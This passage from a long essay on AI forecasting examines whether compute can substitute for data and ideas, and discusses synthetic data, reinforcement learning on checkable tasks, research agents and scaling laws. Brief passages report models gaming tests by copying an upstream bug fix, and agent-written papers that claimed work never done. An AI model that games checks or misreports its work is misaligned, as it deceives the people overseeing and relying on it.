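In both projects, the generator had learned from far more text than the model being trained. Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, to generate training text for one with 300 million. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowledge in the generator's training data, and a developer at the frontier has no better model to use this way. In a cleaner test in 2025, Kim and colleagues trained a model on the 200 million tokens, had it generate text, and then trained a new model of the same size on both the real and the generated text. The new model was clearly better than the first, even though the process used no outside data.

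Mixing in the real text was essential to that result. If each generation of models learns only from the previous one's output, rare material disappears and quality falls, which is called model collapse. Yu and Xiong avoided it by rewarding the generator for staying close to its source. Developers can therefore manage the risk of collapse and use synthetic text to multiply a corpus, but the methods for preventing collapse all require human text, so synthetic text can't yet replace it.

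Developers already use rephrased text at scale. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes a rephrasing method that contributed to a 7-trillion-token dataset for a commercial model. The company behind it sells data curation, so it has an interest in the result. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared prompts and generators and used the best combination to make a 486-billion-token dataset.

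The next table converts the gains into time, assuming that compute quadruples and data needs double every year.

| Method | Compared with | Equivalent increase in text | Years of growth covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five epochs (Chai and Xiong) | One epoch | 3 times | 1.6 |
| Five models with strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | Repeated text | 3.75 times | 1.9 |
| 32 rephrased versions (Kim and colleagues, 2026) | Repeated text with strong weight decay | 1.48 times | 0.6 |
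| 32 inserted explanations (Kim and colleagues, 2026) | Repeated text with strong weight decay | 1.80 times | 0.8 |
| Rewriting adapted to the model (Yu and Xiong) | Repeated text | 3.4 to 5.2 times | 1.8 to 2.4 |

Some of these gains can be combined. Multiplying the first, second and fourth gives about 20 times as much text, or a little over four years of growth. This estimate is generous, because nobody has tested the combination on a model close to the size of the leading ones. Every experiment in the table used models with at most 2 billion parameters.

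### Self-play

In some domains, compute can replace human data completely. AlphaGo Zero is the best-known example. Google DeepMind gave it the rules of Go but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations to find a better move than its network would have chosen alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the winner of each game and the moves the search had chosen, and the improved network played the next games. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

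There is no exchange rate between compute and data here, because the need for human games fell to zero. But Go has three advantages that most work lacks. A program can simulate the game perfectly, as fast as the chips allow, and can identify the winner of every game. In self-play, the opponent also improves as fast as the player, so the games never become too easy.

### Tasks that a program can check

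Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers keeps one of those advantages, the automatic verdict. In the procedure that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model generates several answers to a question, and a program called a verifier scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The training algorithm then makes the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, and the process repeats with another question. People or other models have to supply the questions and verifiers, but nobody has to write out solutions.

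Xiaomi used this method on a large scale. In each training step, its models made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks. Each attempt was more than 100,000 tokens long, so one task produced about two million tokens of training material. Over the full run, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 at a cost of $2.6 million. The smaller model's score rose from 48.7 to 65.7 at a cost of $0.9 million. About 44% of the larger model's cost went on generating attempts, about 44% on training and 13% on grading.

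Those figures don't include the cost of making the tasks, but compute did much of that work too. For some tasks, Xiaomi's AI agents picked a function in an existing program, described what it should do and built an environment for testing new versions. Other tasks came from changes that programmers had published on GitHub, a site for sharing code. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of artificial training environments, describes a project that produced more than 45,000 environments from about 10,000 collections of code. Scores on a standard programming test rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of environments, so each equal gain required multiplying that number by the same factor. *CUA-Gym* (2026) concludes from several such projects that the method hasn't reached its limit. It adds that data is scarcer for agents that operate ordinary desktop software, and that nobody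 has done a comparable scaling study for them.

Compute can also replace slow real apps with artificial ones for training agents. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) estimates that training an agent to use an app takes one million to ten million steps, and that each step in a real app often takes more than a second. Even at one second each, ten million steps in a row would take 116 days. Running 100 copies at once in the cloud costs about $24,000 a day. An artificial version can run faster, and because its internal state is known, a program can check whether the agent succeeded.

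The method depends on the accuracy of the checks. In Xiaomi's early experiments, models asked to fix a bug sometimes downloaded a newer version of the software and copied the fix. The tests passed, so training would have rewarded the copying. Xiaomi used a separate agent to look for such shortcuts and kept repairing the environments until it could find no more. This also takes compute, but that compute is much better used than in training a model five thousand times as long to save some text.

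### Tasks without an automatic check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers.

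Two papers are a small sample, but a larger test had a similar result. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) asked nine leading agents to each write 15 papers following up on existing work in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions scientists had set. An integrity check failed 114 of them, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

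These results measure what agents can do, and a lack of training data is only one possible explanation for them. But compute helps less here because each attempt is expensive and someone has to judge the result. One of Xiaomi's training steps used about 25,000 attempts. If each attempt were a research project with $1,000 of compute, a single step would cost $25 million, about ten times as much as Xiaomi's entire run, and would produce 25,000 papers to judge.

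However, the boundary can move, because some tasks are much easier to judge than to do. Xiaomi also trained its models to design websites, which have no single correct answer. A model compared several designs for the same request and rewarded the better ones, and performance on visual tasks rose during training. Welleck's conditions also made research easier to grade, but a scientist had to write them for each problem, so they were another form of human data that compute did not supply.

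### Robots and private records

Data about the physical world is harder to make because simulators are imperfect. A robot trained in simulation may fail when real objects slip or bend in ways the simulator did not include. Barnett acknowledged in 2023 that the gap between simulation and reality might be large and hard to close, and that few researchers had tried to measure it. Robots can collect real data instead, but faster chips do not speed up the physical events they need to record. Barnett thought AI could still be transformative despite this problem, since people can do nearly 40% of American jobs entirely remotely.

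Many of those remote jobs depend on records that exist only inside companies. Xiaomi had its models build artificial workplaces with realistic files, databases and copies of professional software. A model can learn from these how to reconcile accounts or search a database, but not how a particular insurer handles unusual claims, because that information is not in the model or on the public web. Xiaomi also used development requests from its employees and bought some tasks from data vendors. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* also lists medical data and text in languages other than English as scarce. Developers can often buy such data or sign agreements with its owners to get it, but more chips do not help them obtain it.

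Barnett expected data to be scarce for particular tasks. He thought this was more likely to stall automation than a general lack of text, though he considered a delay of 30 years or more unlikely.

### Which data the premise covers

Premise 3 holds best for data about tasks that a program can check, such as games and much of programming. Forecasters can reasonably treat such data as something developers make with compute. For general text, the premise holds for a few more years of growth, but only with a lot of compute. It mostly fails for expert judgment that no program can replace, physical experience and private records.

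A forecast of when AI will automate programming can therefore leave out data more safely than a forecast of transformative AI, which has to work across the whole economy. This matters for models that infer the date of transformative AI from the date of automated programming. If AI automates researchers' coding on schedule but the rest of their work depends on judgments that are hard to check, transformative AI could arrive later than forecast even if compute grows exactly as predicted.

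## How far compute can buy ideas

Premise 3 is that compute can also partly buy ideas, which for an AI developer mostly means better algorithms. If that is right, a forecaster who tracks compute is already tracking one cause of algorithmic progress. If it is wrong, algorithmic progress could stall or speed up while compute keeps growing at its usual rate.

### Where better algorithms come from

In a 2023 essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett described three possible sources of algorithmic progress. One is theoretical insight that improves performance as soon as it is adopted. Another is insight that works badly on slow hardware and becomes useful only once computers are fast enough. The third is experiment, in which researchers test many candidate algorithms and each trial takes compute. More compute would not produce the first kind of insight, but it would make the second kind useful sooner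 and let researchers run more trials.

Barnett's evidence that compute matters came from older fields of computer science. In 2013 Katja Grace compared several decades of hardware and software progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. The gains from better algorithms were about 50% to 100% as large as the gains from better hardware, according to the summary in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Barnett also cites Koch and colleagues (2022) for a similar result. Robin Hanson noted in 2013 that this match makes sense if hardware drives software, either through insights that need scale or through experiments. Theoretical insight alone would not explain why software kept pace with hardware in several unrelated fields.

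Barnett accepted this inference only tentatively, and there are other explanations. Grace considered her estimates optimistic because people are more likely to notice and measure problems where progress is fast. If the sample leaves out slow fields, software progress will look fast in all the fields that remain. The match is also loose. If Grace's percentages refer to doublings, software could have improved anywhere from 32-fold to 1,000-fold while computers became 1,000 times faster.

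Hardware and software could also improve together because investment drives both, even if neither causes the other. A field that attracts money gets better computers and more researchers in the same years. Compute would then still be a good proxy for effort, but buying more of it would not produce ideas.

The rates match less well in AI itself. In 2020 OpenAI found that the compute needed to equal AlexNet's performance had halved every 16 months since 2012. Under Moore's law, the price of a FLOP halves every 24 months. Developers were doubling the compute in their largest training runs every 3.4 months. Algorithmic efficiency therefore grew one and a half times as fast as compute per dollar, but only about a fifth as fast as the compute used in the largest runs. Compute could still be driving algorithms, with each doubling of compute producing much less than a doubling of efficiency, but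 matching rates could no longer be the evidence for it.

### Breakthroughs that took little compute

In its 2018 analysis, OpenAI listed six influential results that had used modest amounts of compute. The table converts its figures to FLOP.

| Result | What it introduced | Date | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | The design behind most language models | June 2017 | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| *Learning to Align and Translate* | Attention, the transformer's main component | September 2014 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
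| Generative adversarial networks | Image generation by two competing networks | June 2014 | Under 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Adam | A standard method for adjusting parameters | December 2014 | Under 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Word2Vec | Representing words as lists of numbers | October 2013 | Under 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Variational autoencoders | Generating data from a compressed description | December 2013 | Under 5 × 10¹⁴ |

One Nvidia H100 running at a third of its maximum speed could repeat the transformer's training in about six and a half hours. At the September 2026 rental price, that would cost about $20.

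OpenAI chose these examples because they took little compute, so they don't show how common such breakthroughs are. A better source for that is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who did not write the Epoch AI essay. It catalogs 36 pre-training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers explained in detail how they trained them. For each method, Peter Barnett added up the compute for every model in the original paper's experiments. The total for the transformer was 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about five times OpenAI's figure, because it includes the trial versions.

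Nine of the 36 methods took almost no FLOP to develop. These are mostly faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a whole model to check that they worked. Some still required a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among many chips, needed chips with the combined speed of about 50 H100s.

Peter Barnett then calculated how many of the methods researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. They could have developed about half with no more FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, and also about half with no more than eight H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so many of the ideas in a modern model could have been developed with far fewer chips than a leading developer has.

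Excluding methods that took negligible FLOP, the compute used in experiments to develop a new method has grown about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). The training compute of leading language models has grown faster, about fivefold a year, so the experiments have become smaller relative to the models they are meant to improve. If these trends continue, the median method in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Few universities could afford that, but it would be a small project for OpenAI.

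The catalog understates how much compute developers use because it leaves out failed attempts, many of the later tests that showed a method still worked on larger models, and the unpublished methods of closed developers. On the other hand, developers may have used more compute than they needed, since researchers with fewer chips might have designed smaller experiments.

The catalog counts each method once, however much it improved training, which is a bigger problem for forecasting. A cap that allowed half of the methods could have prevented most of the progress or hardly any of it.

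### Ideas that pay off at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute it then took to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM, the main design for language models before the transformer, improved it 7.9-fold. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

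The search for the missing gains involved training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased, so its advantage depended on scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest target for the loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

The mathematics is simple if the reducible part of the loss follows a power law. Suppose it equals A × C^(−a) for an LSTM trained with C FLOP and B × C^(−b) for a transformer, with b larger than a. To match a transformer trained with C FLOP, the LSTM needs more compute by a factor of:

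constant × C^(b/a − 1)

The growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues report imply an exponent of about 0.35, so a hundred times as much compute makes the transformer's advantage about five times as large.

When the estimates are extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the figure used for 2023, switching to the transformer yields a 352-fold gain, adopting the Chinchilla scaling law yields another 3.7-fold, and the other innovations yield only 2.6-fold. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the transformer and Chinchilla account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the full set of innovations might yield only about a 20-fold gain.

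These results depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. With the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters, training it would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 figure. The results also explain only part of the original estimate, which is still 6.5 times as high. But some independent evidence from the middle of the compute range supports them. OpenAI found in 2020 that the transformer could outperform an older translation system with 61 times less training compute, and Gundlach and colleagues' fit gives a similar 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels.

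The transformer took little compute to invent and became valuable because developers had the compute to exploit it. This supports Matthew Barnett's suggestion that some insights need scale. It gives less support to the claim that compute produces ideas, because the extra compute made an existing idea more valuable.

It also means that growth in compute can look like a steady stream of new ideas. Suppose developers train the same kind of transformer every year, each time with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, which is the historical trend. Their algorithms would appear to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against a standard transformer. If compute only doubled each year, the exponent of 0.35 implies that the apparent improvement over the LSTM would fall to about 27% a year, even if researchers were just as inventive.

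This supports using compute as a proxy. A forecaster who extends a separate trend for algorithms would miss that slowdown, whereas one who fits capability to compute alone would include its effect in the slope. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case, in which better algorithms, even a sudden leap, add nothing until there is enough training compute to use them.

### Replacing researchers with experiments

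Matthew Barnett's remaining explanation was that experiments produce better algorithms. If so, a company short of good researchers might compensate by running more experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates how readily companies make this substitution, using 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It tests whether companies gave each employee more research compute when compute became cheaper relative to pay. The strength of this response is the elasticity of substitution, σ.

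With compute measured in FLOP, σ was 2.58, which means compute easily replaces labor. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in experiments close to the size of the largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is near zero, researchers and experiments are useful only in nearly fixed proportions.

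The same history can produce both answers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a FLOP becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company's largest training run grows 1,000-fold, and its research FLOP per employee grow 300-fold. Using 300 times as many FLOP after a tenfold fall in price gives a σ of about 2.5. But an experiment near the size of the largest run now costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and each employee can run 70% fewer of them. Cutting use by only 70% after a hundredfold price rise gives a σ of about 0.26.

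Whitfill and Wu point out that if the FLOP version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change its estimate of σ, but the estimate falls sharply. This evidence for the other version is much weaker than it looks, because they had no annual figures for research compute and assumed that every company's was always a third of its training compute. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, which partly explains why it fits so well.

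The ratio of a third came from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent more on experiments than on final training runs that year. An error of the same size every year would not affect the two estimates, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that both could be wrong if the ratio changed much over time.

The high estimate is also sensitive to the method and data used. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 under which the inputs are complements. Using only data from 2020 onward gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. The low estimate stays near or below zero in all of these checks, but the checks all rely on the same assumed ratio.

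How far compute can buy ideas depends mostly on how large a useful experiment has to be. Peter Barnett's catalog suggests that many can be small. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may not recognize the most valuable ideas in small experiments, because gains that depend on scale look modest at that size. They even consider it possible that some algorithms make small models worse and large ones better. A company could therefore find many minor improvements with a few chips but need far more chips to identify an advance as important as the transformer.

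### Agents that do research

Besides running experiments, developers can now use compute to run AI agents that do research. They can have enough compute for one use but too little for the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the compute that supplies AI labor, and explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. In the model, better technology lets a given amount of compute supply more AI research and reduces the number of tasks that require a human.

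*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments. It used eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The AI system being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The coding agent was the same in every run, and each run had 40 hours on one H100. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and limits, and the best human attempt at each problem was the baseline.

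The study measured skill in units of compute. If an expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and an AI system needs 10, the system has a multiplier of 2. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading systems has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

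The final scores improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. AI systems have recently become much faster at reaching results that experts can reach, but they have not pulled ahead of the experts' best results at the same rate.

More thinking may have helped too. Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Claude Opus 5 keep working while its experiments ran, which increased its multiplier by a factor of 1.38 and the total cost by 53%. The interval for that factor is 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no improvement. If the effect is real, it would cut the chip time needed for a given result by about 28%. That isn't worth the extra cost when the chip time costs $100, as it did here, but it would be well worth it if an experiment cost $1 million.

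The ideas themselves were not very original. An AI system classified 540 of the tested systems' submitted solutions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' solutions contained none either, which may be because 40 hours on one chip is too little for invention. Most of the better solutions combined existing methods in new ways. That can still be useful by the standards of Peter Barnett's catalog, but none of this work resembles the invention of the transformer.

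In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents more freedom. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, such as deception and flattery. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. They shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The best methods also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had never seen.

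For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. On all seven problems the researchers addressed, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while a human researcher cost $150 an hour. A team of five agents therefore reached that point for about $130, not counting the chips that trained the models. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

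Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a fair contest. The agents could learn from each score, while the humans submitted an idea once and could not revise it. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. But cheap compute is what makes that many attempts possible. For problems with a fast and reliable score, a developer can replace some human judgment with more trials.

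### Choosing what to work on

Most research does not come with a score. To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their problems, and the multipliers of the two systems they tried fell by about half. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant. The systems built their own tests, but the older system's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

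AI systems do worse still when they have to judge ideas before anyone has tried them. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had experienced researchers compare proposals for AI safety research and kept 92 pairs on which the researchers had a clear preference. The best AI system, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. Almost all the others were statistically close to guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, despite being among the best systems on general tests of AI agents.

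The human standard is also shaky. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was 53%, hardly better than chance. The 77% applies only to comparisons where they felt confident after discussion and their scores differed widely. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed, so the researchers' agreement doesn't show that they were right.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) matches more than 90,000 AI research proposals against papers from 2026. Six language models wrote the proposals after reading the literature in four fields up to 2025. The models identified the topics and general methods that researchers would take up, but seldom the specific approaches. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on chance of success. The proposals that matched no human paper did worst, which suggests that they were weak ideas rather than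 good ones that researchers had missed.

These weaknesses make it harder to turn compute into ideas, especially when each experiment needs a lot of compute. A developer can test 150 poor ideas for 30 minutes each, but can't test that many at the scale of a leading model. Somebody therefore has to choose the few worth trying at that scale, and human researchers still seem to be better at choosing them.

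### Whether research has sped up

If compute could already replace most research labor, the leading companies should be improving their models faster than before. Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found no significant acceleration in AI research and development as a whole. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved.

The next month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was using the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control some of the compute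 for developing future Gemini models.

Both statements can be true. AI may do a large share of the work and only keep the old trend going, because each improvement takes more effort than the last. The October report may also describe an earlier stage, since a month is a long time at the current pace. Still, the report deserves more weight on this question because it was a formal assessment of whether research had accelerated, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining his company's success in an interview. But it covers only one company, and METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as the historical rate suggests that the effect may already be larger elsewhere.

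### What the premise now means

AI agents strengthen premise 3 for research where a program can quickly score the results, but they add little support for it where researchers must choose between expensive projects. There is no evidence yet that agents can produce a new idea as important as the transformer.

When Matthew Barnett wrote in 2023, humans did nearly all the thinking, and compute could contribute to ideas by making experiments possible or existing ideas more valuable. Developers can now also use compute to do some of the thinking, which changes what it means to say that compute can buy ideas. As with coding agents, this makes compute a better proxy for total effort but makes past trends a poorer guide to the future.

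In the earlier example with equal exponents for compute and staff, compute triples each year and staff grows 1.6-fold, so output grows 2.19-fold a year and the slope on compute is 0.71. If agents did all the research labor and used a constant share of the compute, labor would triple each year too. The slope would rise to 1 and output would triple every year, even if the agents became no more efficient. A forecaster who still used the old slope would underestimate output by a factor of almost five after five years. Google DeepMind's report suggests that the company is still far from that point, but a forecaster who knows only its compute budget cannot tell how far.

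## The bitter lesson and steady returns to scale

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a short essay that compute could determine which ideas last, even though it may not produce every new idea. Supporters of scaling have cited the essay ever since. If he is right, forecasters have less reason to worry about ideas they cannot count. But premise 4, that more compute has kept yielding more capability, needs quantitative evidence as well as historical examples.

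### Sutton's four cases

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers usually plan as if their compute will stay the same, in which case the best way to improve a system is to build in expert knowledge. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more compute becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the rest.

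His first case is chess, where the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive, deep search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, and they complained that brute force was not how people played. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. Researchers had worked hard to avoid search by using knowledge of the game, and that work became irrelevant once others applied search at scale and let programs learn by playing against themselves.

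DARPA, the American defense research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition in the 1970s. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others won with hidden Markov models, a statistical method that required much more computation. Deep learning later improved on those models with even less built-in knowledge and more compute. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed features. Modern networks learn their own features and keep only a few built-in assumptions, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image.

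Sutton found that each time, built-in knowledge helped at first and pleased the researchers, but progress then leveled off, and the breakthrough came from search or learning on a larger scale.

### What the history gives the defense

Human ideas matter in Sutton's account, but the ones that last are those that make use of growing compute, as self-play and hidden Markov models did. A forecaster who accepts this does not have to guess what researchers will think of, because the ideas that matter will make compute more productive. The transformer is a good example, since Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over the older design grows with scale.

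The history does not show when more compute will solve a given problem or how quickly performance will improve. Someone who had learned the bitter lesson from chess in 1997 could have predicted that search would eventually win at Go, but not that it would take about 20 years. Sutton also does not estimate how much a tenfold increase in compute improves performance.

His explanation, falling prices, also covers only part of the recent growth in compute. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year, but the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper performance accounts for only about a quarter of that growth. Most of the rest comes from companies increasing their spending, which they can stop doing.

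### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that general methods move human ingenuity elsewhere instead of removing it. His main example was convolution. A network could in principle learn from scratch that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another corner of the picture, but this would take vastly more compute, so people designed that knowledge into the network. People also choose the architecture and training procedure, and they add knowledge to the training data by labeling it. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" not to count this work.

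He also objected on practical grounds that people learn from a handful of examples where networks need millions, that only very large companies can afford the biggest training runs, and that the power consumption is too high for small robots. He expected hardware to hold the approach back too, because some chip designers were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was heading from one year toward twenty. That prediction has held up poorly, since Nvidia's GB300 is roughly 200 times as powerful as its leading chip of 2016.

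His central point has held up better, and it is close to what critics of compute-centric forecasts say. Brooks wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including the human work. This refutes the view that compute alone is enough. It is a weaker objection to the proxy defense, which accepts that the human work is necessary and assumes that it grows along with compute. Brooks gave no evidence on whether it does, and the spending records only partly support that assumption.

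### Sutton on language models

Sutton is less sure than many people that large language models are the best confirmation of the bitter lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that language models use massive computation, but said they also build in lots of human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which he would count as another instance of the bitter lesson.

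Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answered that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and added scalable methods later, but in practice they got locked into the knowledge-based approach. Developers have since done much of what Patel proposed, at least for tasks whose results can be checked automatically. Xiaomi, for example, improved language models by training them through trial and error on software problems.

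Sutton also put less weight on his own lesson than many of his readers do. He called it an empirical observation about one 70-year period, which need not apply to the next 70.

If he is right about language models, a forecast fitted to them could give a date that is too early or too late, even though the bitter lesson would still be true. Progress might level off before a better method arrives, or the better method might get much more from the same compute.

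### Picking winners afterward

Sutton's disagreement with his followers exposes a weakness in the historical argument, which can fit almost any history if people classify methods after they know the results. Language models count as a success for general methods now, but if another method beats them, they will count as a failure of methods built on human knowledge. Convolutional networks are also ambiguous, since Sutton counts them as general methods and Brooks counts them as products of human design.

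Sutton's choice of cases adds to the problem, because he describes four fields in which compute-heavy methods won but does not list the general methods that used a lot of compute and failed. He also sets no deadline, so his supporters can always say that a losing method has not yet had enough compute. A fair test would be to list all the methods that researchers were pursuing in some year, classify them by how much human knowledge they used, and only then check which ones won.

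The winning methods may also owe their success to the chips available at the time. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, describes AI researcher Sara Hooker's 2020 argument that ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware, not because they are better. Graphics processors, which companies first developed for video games and films, happened to be very good at the matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, notes that Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognized cats, and that a year later other researchers did the same task with two such cores and four graphics processors.

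The pattern still has some value as evidence. Most experts in Sutton's four fields bet against the methods that eventually won, so he did not simply choose methods that had always looked promising. Language has also been a partial test since 2019, because it was not one of his main cases. Sutton told Patel that the success of neural networks at language surprised him, since "language seemed different", and that general-purpose methods had "totally won" the old debate. The bitter lesson is therefore a reasonable guide to which kinds of ideas will matter, but forecasters can't use it to estimate how much capability the next tenfold increase in compute will bring.

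### What steady returns means

Researchers have tried to answer that question by measuring scaling laws. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) traces these laws to work from the early 1990s on how models improve with more data. Researchers later turned to model size and compute as experiments became more expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a team at OpenAI showed that a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls smoothly as compute increases over many orders of magnitude.

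The usual formula is a power law:

L = ε + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is training compute in FLOP. The constant ε is the irreducible error, which remains however good the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, A × C^(−α), is the reducible error. Each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−α), whatever the starting point. With α = 0.05, this factor is about 0.89, so each tenfold rise removes about 11% of the remaining reducible error.

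| Compute | Reducible error | Fall since the previous row | Fall per unit of added compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | |
| 10 | 89.1 | 10.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 79.4 | 9.7 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 70.8 | 8.6 | 0.0096 |

Returns are therefore steady each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, but they shrink with each unit added. One more FLOP reduces the error by α × A × C^(−α − 1), which falls by a factor of about 11 every time compute rises tenfold. Better chips offset only part of this decline. If training compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 49% more FLOP each year, one more dollar buys about 3.6 times less improvement than it did a year earlier.

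Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) calculates that, with such a small exponent, halving the error takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. It describes this scaling as poor but predictable, with progress that has been impressive over time but not relative to the resources used. Companies invested anyway because AI had room to use thousands of times more compute and a small improvement in a model can be worth a lot of money.

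Forecasting requires only that the returns to compute be predictable. A low exponent means that reducing error takes much more compute, but a forecaster who knows the exponent and the future supply of compute can calculate future error just as well as if the exponent were high.

### The condition behind the power law

The OpenAI team attached a condition. Loss follows a power law in compute, data or model size only when neither of the other two is holding it back. The reason is easier to see in a formula with N parameters and D tokens of data:

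L = ε + A / N^μ + B / D^ν

Training compute C is proportional to N × D. Choosing N and D to minimize the loss for a given amount of compute keeps the two error terms in constant proportion, and the reducible error falls as C^(−μν/(μ + ν)). If μ and ν are both 0.3, the exponent on compute is 0.15, and a tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the reducible error. The exponent is lower than 0.3 because the added compute is used both to enlarge the model and to train it on more data.

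If the developer runs out of data, D stops growing and the last term stops shrinking. More compute can then make the model larger, but it can't reduce the loss below ε + B / D^ν. So premise 4 isn't independent of the others. Returns to compute are steady when data grows with it, whether developers buy the data or find ways to make it.

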